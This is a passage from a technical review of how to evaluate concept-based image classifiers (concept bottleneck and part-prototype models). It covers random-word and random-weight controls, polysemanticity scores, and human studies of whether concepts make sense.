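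The concept lists contain errors that survive filtering. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, give examples from the published lists for CUB. Label-free CBM's list includes "A Mohs hardness of 10", which is a property of diamonds, and "Loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show. Another model's list includes "A trackpad or mouse". LaBo's includes a phrase about being named after Anna Mary Robertson, the painter Grandma Moses. GPT-3 probably wrote it for Anna's hummingbird, which is named after a French duchess. The phrase is false and describes nothing visible, but it contains part of the species' name, which CLIP may well link to the right photographs. LaBo's selection rule favours phrases with such a link, whether or not they describe the bird.

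Discover-then-Name (DN-CBM) trains a sparse autoencoder and then names its units. Each unit, when active, adds its own vector to the reconstructed features. DN-CBM compares this vector with CLIP's vectors for a long list of words and names the unit after the word with the nearest vector, even if that vector is far away. It then trains a classifier on the units' activations.

### Random words and random weights

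If these classifiers depended on the meaning of the words, they should perform worse when the words are replaced with nonsense. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this on CUB in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. For each "concept", they drew one to five random words from the English vocabulary. They then scored the results with CLIP and trained a linear classifier on the scores.

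With 512 concepts, a model using random words classified the birds as accurately as one using attributes written by GPT-3. Halving the number to 256 made little difference, but with 64 concepts, accuracy with random words fell sharply.

Yan, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the features. The CLIP model they used represents an image as 512 numbers. Vectors for unrelated words are nearly at right angles to one another, so 512 of them work like a new set of coordinates for the same space. The similarity scores between an image and those words therefore preserve nearly all the information in the image features, whatever the words mean.

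A second control, which used colour combinations followed by "wings" (such as "red wings") as concepts, supports this explanation. Their vectors were very similar and lost information in a large bottleneck. But in a small bottleneck, these concepts did better than random words, presumably because wing colour has something to do with birds.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, turned the argument about size into a theorem. They consider a concept layer whose weights are random numbers, so that its k scores are random mixtures of the d image features. Let w be the weights of any linear classifier that works directly on the features. A classifier that sees only the k random scores can imitate it with an expected squared error of at most

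λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. Each score is one equation about d unknown features. With d independent equations, one can solve for all the features, so the classifier loses nothing. With 512 features, 128 random concepts bring the bound down to 75 percent of its starting value, and 256 bring it down to 50 percent.

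The size of the list is only part of this, because a class may use just a few of the concepts. Srivastava and colleagues therefore count the effective concepts, meaning the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer. They propose comparing models at the same count, particularly at five, which is few enough for a person to read. Each cell in the table gives class accuracy on CUB in percent, first at five effective concepts and then averaged over six settings from five to 30.

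| Concept layer | CLIP image network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 25.4 / 40.1 | 68.9 / 73.4 |
| Label-free CBM | 31.4 / 52.7 | 53.5 / 69.1 |
| LaBo | 42.0 / 59.3 | – |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4 / 66.0 | 75.8 / 75.8 |

VLG-CBM is their own model. It trains on concept labels from an object detector that looks for each phrase in the image.

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that random layers do much worse at five concepts per class, so accuracy at that setting reflects meaning. This was true with the CLIP network and on ImageNet, where random weights reached 18.0 percent and Label-free CBM 52.9 percent. But with ResNet-18, the random layer beat Label-free CBM by 15 points and came within seven points of VLG-CBM. This is probably because the network had already been trained to recognise CUB's species, as is usual in work on Label-free CBM. Its features separate the species so well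 that a few of 512 random mixtures of those features will help identify any given species. Researchers who limit the number of concepts therefore still need to run the random control on the same network.

The random-weight control shows how much the image features alone can achieve, while the random-word control keeps CLIP's text vectors and removes only the connection with birds. A milder control uses sensible phrases written for a different task. When Yan, Wang and colleagues selected 32 attributes from a list written for ImageNet's classes, accuracy on CUB was 60.4 percent, compared with 60.3 percent for a list written for CUB's birds. The ImageNet list had some relevance, because ImageNet includes dozens of bird species. But their search picks whichever phrases help to separate the species, and it evidently works about as well without phrases written about those species.

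Bird classification was also slightly more accurate with the best 16 phrases (48.6 percent) than with all 312 of the annotators' yes-or-no labels (47.4 percent). The human labels are noisy, but the exact values of the 16 scores probably also carry information that the phrases don't describe (leakage).

A similar result holds for CLIP without a bottleneck. CLIP can classify images with no further training by comparing them with texts that contain the class names, and adding GPT-written descriptions to these texts raises its accuracy. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, matched those results by adding random words and characters instead. A gain in accuracy from sensible descriptions is therefore not evidence that the model used what they describe. The experiment doesn't show that a CBM's concept scores are meaningless, because the class name remains in the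 text.

Large bottlenecks also make the displayed concept names a poor summary of a prediction. Srivastava and colleagues removed all but the five largest weights for each class on CUB. This changed 49 percent of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81 percent of LaBo's, but only 0.1 percent of those from VLG-CBM, a model they had already limited to five concepts per class. Even if the top five names were all correct, someone reading them for Label-free CBM or LaBo would often miss concepts that decided the class.

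### Vision-language labels compared with human labels

Class accuracy doesn't measure whether the names are right, so the concept scores have to be compared with human labels for the same concepts. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) did this for bottlenecks that use CLIP's scores directly. On CUB, class accuracy was 75.8 percent and concept accuracy was 24.4 percent. On AwA2, a dataset of animals, they were 90.1 and 49.0 percent. Always answering "absent" on CUB would score far above 24.4 percent by the usual measure, so part of the problem may be how the scores were converted into yes-or-no answers.

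Debole and colleagues made a broader comparison in the journal *Machine Learning*. They gave every model the same concept list, taken from the human annotations, which rules out bad phrases as an explanation. They used three datasets: CUB, CelebA (faces, with concepts such as "eyeglasses") and Shapes3d (computer-drawn objects of different shapes and colours). The baseline is a CBM trained on the human labels. "LLaVA labels" is a CBM trained on labels from LLaVA, a vision-language model asked whether each concept was present in each training image.

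In each cell, the first number is the F1 score for the class and the second is the average AUC for the concepts.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| LLaVA labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
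| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

Label-free CBM nearly matches the baseline's class score on Shapes3d and CUB and beats it on CelebA, but its concepts are far worse on all three datasets. Its concepts also overlap more. On CUB, its disentanglement score was 0.19, compared with 0.75 for the baseline. The score reaches 1 when each learned concept predicts only one human concept.

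Many of the AUC values are puzzling because they are below 0.5, which random scores would give. A true AUC of 0.25 would mean that the scores rank images backwards, and reversing them would give 0.75. CLIP is unlikely to rank images backwards for most bird attributes. The values would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, where random scores give roughly the share of images with the concept, about 0.2 on CUB. This is only a guess, because Debole and colleagues define the measure as the ordinary AUC. The gap between human and machine labels is large either way, but the individual values shouldn't be compared with AUCs from other papers.

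VLG-CBM's good result on CUB should also be interpreted cautiously. Debole and colleagues attribute it to the detector's labels, which agreed with the human ones with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On the other two datasets, precision was 0.56 and 0.18. In VLG-CBM's original procedure, the detector looks only for the phrases listed for the image's own class. If the same was true here, it could never report an attribute missing from the species' list, and close agreement with CUB's class-level labels would be almost guaranteed. Labels made this way also depend on the species, because a clearly visible red crown counts as absent if the language model did not list it for that bird.

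In the SUB test, models with CLIP's scores found the swapped-in attribute four to five times as often as they would have by chance. So the names carry some information about the picture, but much less than a user would assume from the classifier's accuracy.

### Whether the concept has one meaning

A polysemantic unit, such as one that responds to red crowns in some images and to tree bark in others, has no correct one-word name. Before testing a name, one should therefore check that the concept has a single meaning. CBM-Bench has three scores for this, all based on attribution maps.

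Semantic coherence is the comparison of DINOv2 features between highlighted regions that came up in the section on grounding. If u(x) is the weighted average of these features for image x, scaled to length 1, the score is

coherence = average of u(x) · u(x′) over all pairs of images

The pairs for a labelled concept come from images that people marked as showing it, while those for a discovered concept come from images in which it is active.

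The six CBMs with labelled concepts scored 0.42 to 0.45 on PartImageNet, between the earlier figures for CUB and Pascal-Part. The score for randomly chosen regions is unclear. That baseline may be fairly high on CUB, where nearly every picture shows a bird.

Concept Polysemantic Entropy (CPE) uses language. It takes the 15 images in which a concept is strongest, cuts out the highlighted regions and has a vision-language model describe each in a short phrase. After merging phrases with the same meaning, it computes

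CPE = −Σ q log q / log m

where m is the number of different meanings and q is the share of the descriptions with each meaning. Suppose 12 regions are "red head" and three are "tree bark". CPE is then 0.72. With a split of eight and seven, it is almost 1, the maximum. When there are too few meanings, the calculation adds dummy ones, so even a concept with a single meaning can score above zero.

The Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS), which Alshami and colleagues introduced, leaves out the descriptions. It takes the DINOv2 vectors u for the top 15 images and sorts them into two to six clusters. For each vector, let a be its average distance to the others in its cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is the average of

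(b − a) / max(a, b)

and is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart. A concept counts as polysemantic if its best clustering has a silhouette of at least τ, and VPS is the share of such concepts in the model.

Alshami and colleagues applied these scores to five models that discover their own concepts. Two of them, MSAE and CFM, use Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones to learn both coarse and fine concepts. The table shows results on 5,000 COCO images of everyday scenes, with τ set to 0.10.

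| Model | Source of the concepts | VPS (lower is better) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | Matryoshka autoencoder | 33% | 0.27 |
| D-CBM | clusters of image segments | 38% | 0.19 |
| MSAE | Matryoshka autoencoder | 39% | 0.35 |
| DN-CBM | ordinary sparse autoencoder | 62% | 0.19 |
| SALF-CBM | CLIP scores for image regions | 65% | 0.16 |

CFM and MSAE also had the lowest VPS on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. Coherence was low for all five models on these datasets, especially PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. MSAE had the highest average coherence, but its concepts ranged from completely incoherent to very coherent.

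A concept with no consistent meaning can still score well on VPS. If its 15 regions show 15 unrelated things, they form no clear clusters, so the silhouette is low and the concept counts as having one meaning. Its coherence would also be low, and VPS therefore needs to be read together with coherence. D-CBM has the second-best VPS in the table but little more than half of MSAE's coherence, so some of its concepts may be scattered in this way.

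CPE gives almost the opposite ranking. It rates all five models as highly polysemantic, with CFM and MSAE among the worst. Alshami and colleagues reject this result because it contradicts example images and earlier user studies of these models. They attribute it to descriptions that miss fine visual detail and masks that depend on an arbitrary threshold. In their user study, which the next section covers, both scores agreed somewhat with people's judgments, VPS more so than CPE.

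The conflict may be partly real. Fine-grained units can respond to patterns that look alike but have no common name, and a language model would then describe them differently each time. Such a unit would have a good VPS and a bad CPE. VPS is the better guide to whether a concept is visually uniform, but a tester shouldn't dismiss the scattered descriptions, since they suggest that one word may not be enough to name the concept.

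All three scores rely on another model to measure similarity. If DINOv2 represents red crowns and red throats similarly, a unit that mixes them will score as coherent. Alshami and colleagues repeated VPS with two other vision networks. CFM and MSAE still did best at low values of τ, but some rankings changed at higher values, especially on CUB. CFM is built on features related to DINO, so it and the scoring model may make some of the same errors. The attribution maps also came from different methods for different models.

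A simpler check, which needs no judge, is to measure how many images activate a unit. The 15 strongest images reveal little about a unit that is weakly active almost everywhere. On CUB, DN-CBM used 1,257 of its units at least once, and an average photograph activated 615 of them, so a unit in use was active in about half of the photographs on average. The share was 9 percent for MSAE and 1.5 percent for CFM. If a unit called "woodpecker" is active in half of all bird photographs, the name describes at best its strongest responses, while the classifier also uses the weak ones.

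### Comparing discovered concepts with human ones

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a network's features about equally well with many different dictionaries. Small changes to its settings or its random start can produce quite different units, so good reconstruction doesn't single out the right concepts. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, propose checking whether a dictionary contains concepts that people have already labelled. They train a CBM and an autoencoder on the same image network and compare them in several ways, including these:

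- Coverage is the share of the CBM's concept directions that one can rebuild by adding up a few autoencoder directions with positive weights.
- R² is how well a linear formula can predict the CBM's concept scores from all the autoencoder's activations together, with 1 as the best value.
- Alignment is how strongly the average autoencoder unit correlates with its closest CBM concept, averaged over a comparison of directions and one of activations.

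As a control, they ran the same comparison with an untrained autoencoder that had random weights.

| Network and dataset | Autoencoder | Coverage | R² | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.083 |
| | random | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.060 |
| Vision transformer, CUB | trained | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.092 |
| | random | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.092 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.208 |
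| | random | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.101 |

The random dictionary has higher coverage every time. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random directions spread out in the feature space, so they can be combined into almost anything. Enough random mixtures preserve the information in the features, which explains both the random dictionary's R² of 0.85 on CUB and the success of random bottlenecks. Without the random control, an R² of 0.96 would look like proof that the autoencoder had found the human concepts.

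Training improves alignment, most clearly on ImageNet. On CUB, the units as a group contain information about human concepts, but single units rarely match single concepts, and with the vision transformer they match no better than random units. The measure averages over all units, including those for which people never made a label, so low alignment isn't a failure in itself. However, it does mean that naming each unit with a single birdwatching term will often misdescribe it.

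### Tests that a name should pass

A name makes a prediction about which images will activate the concept, and one can test this prediction like any other. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the name, some rival names and the result that would count as a pass, before looking at any test images.
2. Collect photographs that played no part in choosing the name, including many in which the concept is weak or inactive. Have people mark where each name applies. If CLIP chose the name, CLIP shouldn't also do the marking.
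3. Check that the name predicts the concept's activity better than names drawn at random and better than near misses, which are names for things that usually occur together with the named one.
4. Remove the named thing from the images and leave the rest alone. The concept should become inactive.

Suppose a naming method calls a unit "red crown". The tester chooses "woodpecker" as a near miss and collects 400 new photographs. The numbers in this example are invented.

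| Photographs | Number | Unit active |
|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker with a red crown | 90 | 81 |
| Woodpecker without a red crown | 10 | 9 |
| Other bird with a red crown | 10 | 1 |
| Other bird without a red crown | 290 | 14 |

The unit is active in 82 of the 100 photographs with a red crown (82 percent) and in 23 of the 300 without one (8 percent), a difference of 74 percentage points. For 100 attributes drawn at random from CUB's list, the largest difference is 35 points. A tester who relied on this comparison alone would accept the name.

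For "woodpecker", however, the figures are 90 and 5 percent, a difference of 85 points. The most informative photographs are the 20 to which only one of the two names applies. The unit is active for nine of the ten woodpeckers without a red crown, but for only one of the ten red-crowned birds that are not woodpeckers. "Red crown" scored well only because most of the red-crowned birds in the collection were woodpeckers.

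The tester then recolours the crown black in the 81 photographs of red-crowned woodpeckers that activated the unit. The unit stays active in 77 of them. As a control, the tester instead recolours a patch of wing of the same size, and the unit stays active in 78. The crown's colour makes almost no difference to the unit, so the name fails the test.

If the unit is renamed "woodpecker", the 85 points should not be reported as support, because the new name comes from the same photographs. The unit may instead be responding to any bird on a trunk, since woodpeckers usually cling to tree trunks, as do nuthatches and treecreepers. The new name should be tested on new photographs, with "bird on a trunk" among the near misses.

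SUB already provides the edited images for some CUB attributes. Nobody can test thousands of units this way, but a tester can draw a random sample and report how many names pass. If 30 out of 50 pass, the share for the whole model is probably between about 46 and 74 percent. Testing only the units with the most convincing example images would give a much higher figure that doesn't represent the whole model.

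### Concepts without a word

A concept may be useful even if no word fits it. Rocchi and colleagues treat human concept sets as only a partial reference, because those sets reflect people's choices, biases and limited time for labeling. An autoencoder with thousands of units should find concepts missing from a list of 112 bird attributes. For example, a feather texture that separates two similar sparrows could be real, consistent and informative without having a name.

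Marconato and colleagues' definition of alignment requires that a person understand the factor a score follows, but that understanding doesn't have to involve a word. Someone might learn from examples to recognise the texture and predict reliably when the unit will be active.

The objection is a reason to keep the concept, but not its name. If no word passes the tests, a model can label the unit with a number and show example images ranging from strong to weak activation. Users then know they need to learn what the unit detects before relying on its score. A wrong word hides this and invites harmful corrections. For example, a user who sees a woodpecker with a black crown might switch off a "red crown" unit that actually detects woodpeckers.

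## Asking people whether the concepts make sense

When a model shows a concept as a patch, or as a number with example images, users have to work out what it means. Researchers have tested whether people can do this, and the results depend heavily on what people are asked. In one set of experiments, people accepted 95 percent of a network's prototypes as good patches. But when they saw a prototype next to the region it had matched, they thought the two showed the same concept only 43 percent of the time.

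### Is the patch a recognisable part?

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, ran these experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They trained six part-prototype networks on three datasets: the birds in CUB, a set of car models, and seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves from ImageNet. One network, SPARROW, is a variant of ProtoPNet designed to give each prototype a narrow, distinct meaning.

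Workers saw two prototypes from different networks, each shown as an outlined patch in its training photograph. They had to imagine someone pointing to the patch and saying, for instance, "This is a bird because of this part." A good patch contained only identifying parts of the animal or car. Workers could choose one patch, both or neither.

The table gives the share of prototypes they accepted and the results of two other experiments covered below. The last column repeats the consistency scores that Huang and colleagues measured on CUB. All figures are percentages.

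| Network | Patch accepted | Match shows the same concept | Model's class guessed | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 | 47–63 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – | 10–22 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 | 15–32 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 | 32–49 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 | 40–61 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 | – |

Workers rejected more than a third of the prototypes from four of the six networks. SPARROW did no better than ACE, a method that finds concepts by clustering pieces of images and doesn't classify anything. Workers accepted 53.3 percent of ACE's patches.

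An accepted patch shows that the prototype comes from a sensible place in one training photograph. Workers didn't have to say what the part was, and they didn't see what else the prototype matched. ProtoTree's patches did very well in this test, although by Huang and colleagues' measure its prototypes were the least likely to stay on one part.

Davoodi and colleagues also ran a version in which workers had to choose one of the two patches. Workers chose Deformable ProtoPNet's patch in only 38 percent of these comparisons, although they accepted 60 percent of its patches when they could choose both or neither. Forced choices can rank networks, but the average across networks is always 50 percent, however good or bad the patches are.

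### Do two matched patches show the same thing?

In the second experiment, Davoodi and colleagues showed workers the prototypes that mattered most for classifying a photograph, each next to the region it had matched. Workers saw two of these pairs at a time and chose the pair whose regions were conceptually closer, or answered "both" or "neither". The instructions gave a cat's face and a cat's paws as an example of regions that don't match.

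No network scored above 43 percent when people could answer "neither". TesNet and ProtoPNet scored too close together to tell which did better, since each percentage has a margin of error of about four points if the methods got equal shares of the 1,984 comparisons. When people had to choose, TesNet won 72 percent of its comparisons and ProtoPNet 64 percent, which would have looked good without the results from the "neither" option.

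The low figures may partly reflect how the regions were drawn. Workers judged outlines around the strongest part of a heatmap, which can be in the wrong place, especially for ProtoTree, as an earlier section described. Redrawing the patches might raise or lower the scores. There was also no upper reference point, such as a score for pairs of patches that both show a bird's beak according to CUB's annotators. Workers may be strict even about those. ACE, which uses simple clustering, gives a rough lower reference point. People saw the same concept in 30.6 percent of its pairs, and the best network scored only 12 percentage points higher.

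Davoodi and colleagues also trained a TesNet with only seven prototypes, one for each group of animals in the ImageNet set. It reached about 88 percent accuracy even though its prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched, which suggests that the problem is real. Like the bird classifier that used car prototypes, it only needed similarities that differed between classes to be accurate.

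*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared people's similarity ratings with the networks' own scores. The project covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two heatmap methods in 19 studies, each with 50 Mechanical Turk workers. Workers rated pairs of patches from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar). For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06).

For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another, neither statistically significant, and conclude that there is a gap between similarity as the network measures it and as people judge it. They were looking for a negative correlation, so they probably numbered the prototypes from 1 for the network's best match downwards. With that numbering, a negative correlation would mean that people and the network tended to agree, and −1 would be perfect agreement.

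The sample was also tiny. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, imply ten data points, presumably the ten ranks in an explanation. With so few, a correlation has to reach about −0.65 to be significant. The reported correlation of −0.52 is compatible with anything from strong agreement (−0.87) to slight disagreement (0.16). These data therefore can't show whether people see similarity the way ProtoPNet does, and the 40 percent from Davoodi and colleagues is better evidence of a mismatch.

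### Does the named concept apply to the image?

For concepts with names, one can show people the name and some photographs and ask which photographs it describes. Yang and colleagues did this for LaBo, the model that scores GPT-3's phrases with CLIP. They used two measures:

- Factuality is the share of ten photographs of a class that people select as fitting a phrase the model uses for that class.
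- Groundability is the share of the ten photographs with the highest CLIP score for the phrase that people select as fitting it.

If the phrase "red crown" has a large weight for a woodpecker, factuality measures whether photographs of that woodpecker show a red crown, and groundability measures whether CLIP detects red crowns.

Yang and colleagues drew 20 classes from each of 11 datasets and took the five phrases with the largest weights for each class. Three people judged each phrase. The table shows the average percentages for LaBo and two simplified versions.

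| Version | Factuality | Groundability |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 24.0 | 14.1 |
| Phrases picked at random from GPT-3's list | 22.8 | 22.5 |
| Random starting weights | 14.1 | 20.2 |

On average, people thought a phrase described fewer than two of the ten photographs CLIP ranked highest for it. Most phrases were understandable. Raters called 8.0 percent nonsensical and 4.8 percent not visual, and 10.2 percent contained words they didn't know. A phrase can thus make sense and still poorly describe what its score measures.

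Yang and colleagues describe LaBo's concepts as largely understandable, visual and factual. The ratings support "understandable" and "visual" much better than "factual". One of the three most heavily weighted phrases for the arctic tern is about breeding in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia. One of the top three for "horse" describes a large bed in the back for carrying cargo, which presumably came from GPT-3's text about trucks.

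LaBo's method of selecting phrases seems to make the concepts less groundable. Compared with random selection, it lowered groundability from 22.5 to 14.1 percent, though it raised average class accuracy from 85.1 to 85.7 percent when the models had all the training images. Yang and colleagues suggest that the method favours specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images. On ImageNet alone, however, the full method scored higher than both simplified versions on both measures.

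LaBo normally starts training with a larger weight between each phrase and the class GPT-3 wrote it for. The last row of the table shows the result without these larger starting weights: the phrases that ended up with the largest weights were true of the class much less often. Part of LaBo's factuality therefore comes from GPT-3's pairing of phrases and classes, and that part is weak evidence of what the classifier learned from the images.

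A factuality of 100 percent would be an unreasonable target, since by Bader and colleagues' count even CUB's annotators marked a species' listed attributes in only 57.5 percent of its photographs. LaBo's 24 percent is still far below that. Some of the datasets also consist of very small, blurry pictures, which Yang and colleagues say lowered the scores. Showing people ten randomly chosen photographs per phrase would give a useful baseline for groundability. If people selected 10 percent of those, a groundability of 14.1 percent would mean that CLIP's ranking was barely better than chance.

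### Can people predict the model or catch its mistakes?

People may want an explanation to understand what the model did or to decide whether to believe it. Davoodi and colleagues tested the first use. For each photograph, workers saw the ten most similar prototypes and, for each one, the region it matched, a confidence value, and its class number. They then guessed which class the model had chosen. They were right 96.0 percent of the time for ProtoPNet and between 85 and 93 percent of the time for three other networks.

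But a worker could have given the right answer without looking at the pictures. If six of the ten rows list class 12 with high confidence and the other four list different classes, class 12 is the obvious guess, whatever the patches show. The instructions even told workers to look at the class numbers. The experiment shows that people can follow the arithmetic of adding up similarities, but testing whether the patches contributed anything would require a version with the pictures greyed out.

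The test also left out the harder photographs. Davoodi and colleagues kept only those for which the network would have made the same choice using just its ten strongest prototypes. On CUB, only 12 percent of ProtoPool's decisions stayed the same under that limit, and only 39 percent did with 100 of its 202 prototypes. Each ProtoPool prototype can belong to several classes, and workers guessed the network's choice only 48.8 percent of the time even on the remaining photographs.

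Kim and colleagues studied the second use, deciding whether to believe a prediction. In their agreement task, workers saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was correct. In their distinction task, workers saw explanations for four species and had to pick the correct one. Workers did not see the species names in either task. Here are the results on CUB, in percent.

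| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference | Right explanation picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 | 33.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet heatmap | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 | 45.6 |

Workers believed more than half of the wrong predictions in every case. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting a conclusion one already has in mind. A worker who is given a species and an explanation for it may look for similarities between the patches and overlook the differences.

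For ProtoPNet, the evidence for such a bias is weak. The 50 workers believed 53.6 percent of its wrong predictions, with a margin of error of about ten points, and flipping a coin would give 50 percent. The figure does show that people were bad at noticing ProtoPNet's mistakes. All 19 studies included explanations, so they can't show whether people would have believed fewer wrong predictions without them.

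The difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone, because it shows how well people could tell correct predictions from wrong ones. ProtoPNet has the largest difference in the table, but its explanations have the advantage of including training photographs of the predicted species, which the heatmaps lack. When Kim and colleagues added three photographs of the predicted species to the heatmaps, the difference rose to 20.0 points for Grad-CAM and 28.0 for BagNet. Some of the benefit of prototypes may therefore come simply from seeing other pictures of the species.

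ProtoPNet's 54.5 percent in the distinction task is well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. However, Kim and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree only on photographs that the networks had classified correctly. With Grad-CAM, workers picked the right explanation 71.2 percent of the time when the model had classified the photograph correctly and 26.4 percent when it had not. An explanation that helps only when the model is right isn't much use for catching errors, and these data don't show whether prototypes do better.

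The two ProtoPNet results, 96.0 and 54.5 percent, are for nearly the same task. In the distinction task, the model was right every time, so workers who picked the correct species also picked the model's choice. But Kim and colleagues had removed the similarity scores and shuffled the prototypes, so workers could rely only on how similar the patches looked. This supports the suspicion that the 96.0 percent came mainly from the similarity scores.

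Workers did understand the principle. They gave an average similarity of 2.9 out of 4 to the prototypes of the species they chose and about 2 to those of the species they rejected. For ProtoTree, workers answered 86.5 percent of questions correctly in a warm-up exercise with a simple decision tree for fruit, so confusion about trees doesn't explain the poor results. Kim and colleagues had also simplified the task by asking workers to judge only the last two decision points on the path, out of 511 in the real tree.

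People's sense of how well they understood a model was a poor guide to their performance. Across the studies, workers rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing how they had done. On average, they wanted a model to be 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would give up explanations in a high-risk setting such as self-driving. These answers give some indication of demand for explanations, but they aren't evidence that the explanations work.

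### Davoodi and colleagues' criticisms of HIVE

Davoodi and colleagues designed their experiments partly in response to HIVE. They object that HIVE tested only two part-prototype networks, on one dataset, and that people interpret the steps of a rating scale differently. They also point out that ProtoPNet's rectangles often include much more than the area that matched, a problem their own outlines avoid. In one of their examples, the heatmap highlights only background, but the rectangle around it includes part of the animal. These criticisms are fair, and the problem with rating scales is another reason for caution about the similarity correlations.

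They also criticise Kim and colleagues for measuring the prototypes against species labels when the workers probably couldn't tell 200 species apart. Kim and colleagues chose birds for this reason, so that workers would have to rely on the explanations. But someone who has never compared two sparrows may miss a difference that is plainly visible in the patches, and the result then reflects the viewer's inexperience as much as the quality of the explanation.

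The remaining objection is that HIVE hides the similarity scores and groups the prototypes by species, which isn't how the network combines them. That matters for testing whether people can follow the calculation, but hiding the scores is better for testing whether the concepts mean anything to people, because workers then can't read the answer off them.

### Do automatic scores agree with people?

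Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers want to know which automatic scores can replace them. The consistency score doesn't predict the human results well. Among the five networks with both kinds of result, its ranking has no correlation with the ranking by accepted patches and a correlation of 0.5 with the ranking by matched concepts. ProtoPNet, for example, ranks fourth in consistency but second in matched concepts, and ProtoPool ranks third in consistency but last in matched concepts. Five networks are too few for either correlation to mean much.

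These results are compatible. Davoodi and colleagues used one image network and three datasets, while Huang and colleagues used five image networks and only birds. The consistency score also depends only on where a prototype lands, but people could see that one head was striped and the other plain. So a prototype can land on the head every time and still produce matches that look unrelated to a person.

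Kim and colleagues compared people's answers with three measures of how well Grad-CAM's heatmaps fell on the bird, including the Energy Pointing Game (EPG). The measures had close to zero correlation with people's confidence in a prediction and no meaningful relationship with their choices in the distinction task.

The likely reason is that almost every heatmap highlighted the bird, whichever species it was meant to explain. Even for wrong predictions, the peak of the heatmap was on the bird 83 percent of the time. A measure that is high for both right and wrong species can't help people tell them apart. This result doesn't rule out EPG as a test of concept grounding, where the target is one part of the bird. People's confidence is also the wrong standard for judging such a test, because an explanation can convince people while pointing to the wrong place.

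The most recent comparison, by Alshami and colleagues, concerns the two scores for whether a discovered concept has more than one meaning. They showed 45 people sets of five highlighted image regions, one set for each of 60 concepts, and had them judge how mixed each concept was. The people agreed with one another reasonably well. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.698. It compares the disagreement between raters with what one would expect by chance:

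α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

The visual score, VPS, had a rank correlation of 0.513 with people's judgements, and the language-based score, CPE, had one of 0.175. These correlations seem to favour VPS, but the weaker one has the smaller p-value (0.002 for CPE and 0.023 for VPS), which is impossible if both come from the same 60 concepts. With 60 concepts, the p-values would be far below 0.001 for VPS and about 0.18 for CPE.

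The published values would fit about 20 data points for VPS and about 300 for CPE. The study divided the concepts into three groups, each with 20 concepts and 15 people, so one group would produce 20 average ratings and 300 individual ones. If the VPS correlation was calculated from averages and the CPE correlation from individual ratings, the comparison is unfair to CPE, because individual ratings are noisier and pull a correlation towards zero. This is only a guess, and a misprint would also explain the numbers. With 20 concepts, the true correlation for VPS could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. VPS may be useful for screening concepts at first, but it doesn't replace asking people.

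### Designing a study

A study of a concept-based model should test the claim its developers want to make. If they claim that users can catch errors, for example, it isn't enough to ask whether the patches look sensible. The following points apply to most designs:

- **Draw the concepts at random.** A random sample of all concepts suits claims about the whole model, and a sample of those with the largest weights, as in the LaBo study, suits claims about the explanations that users see.
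- **Add controls at both ends.** Pairs of unrelated patches show how often people see a similarity that isn't there. Pairs that annotators have marked as the same part show how strict people are. One group should also do the task without any explanation, and another with ordinary example photographs in place of the prototypes.
- **Hide anything that gives away the answer.** This includes class names, and also similarity scores or class numbers if the study is about what the patches mean. A second group can use the full display to show how the model would work in practice.
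- **Offer "neither" or "none".** Without it, people have to endorse something, and even a set of meaningless concepts will produce a winner.
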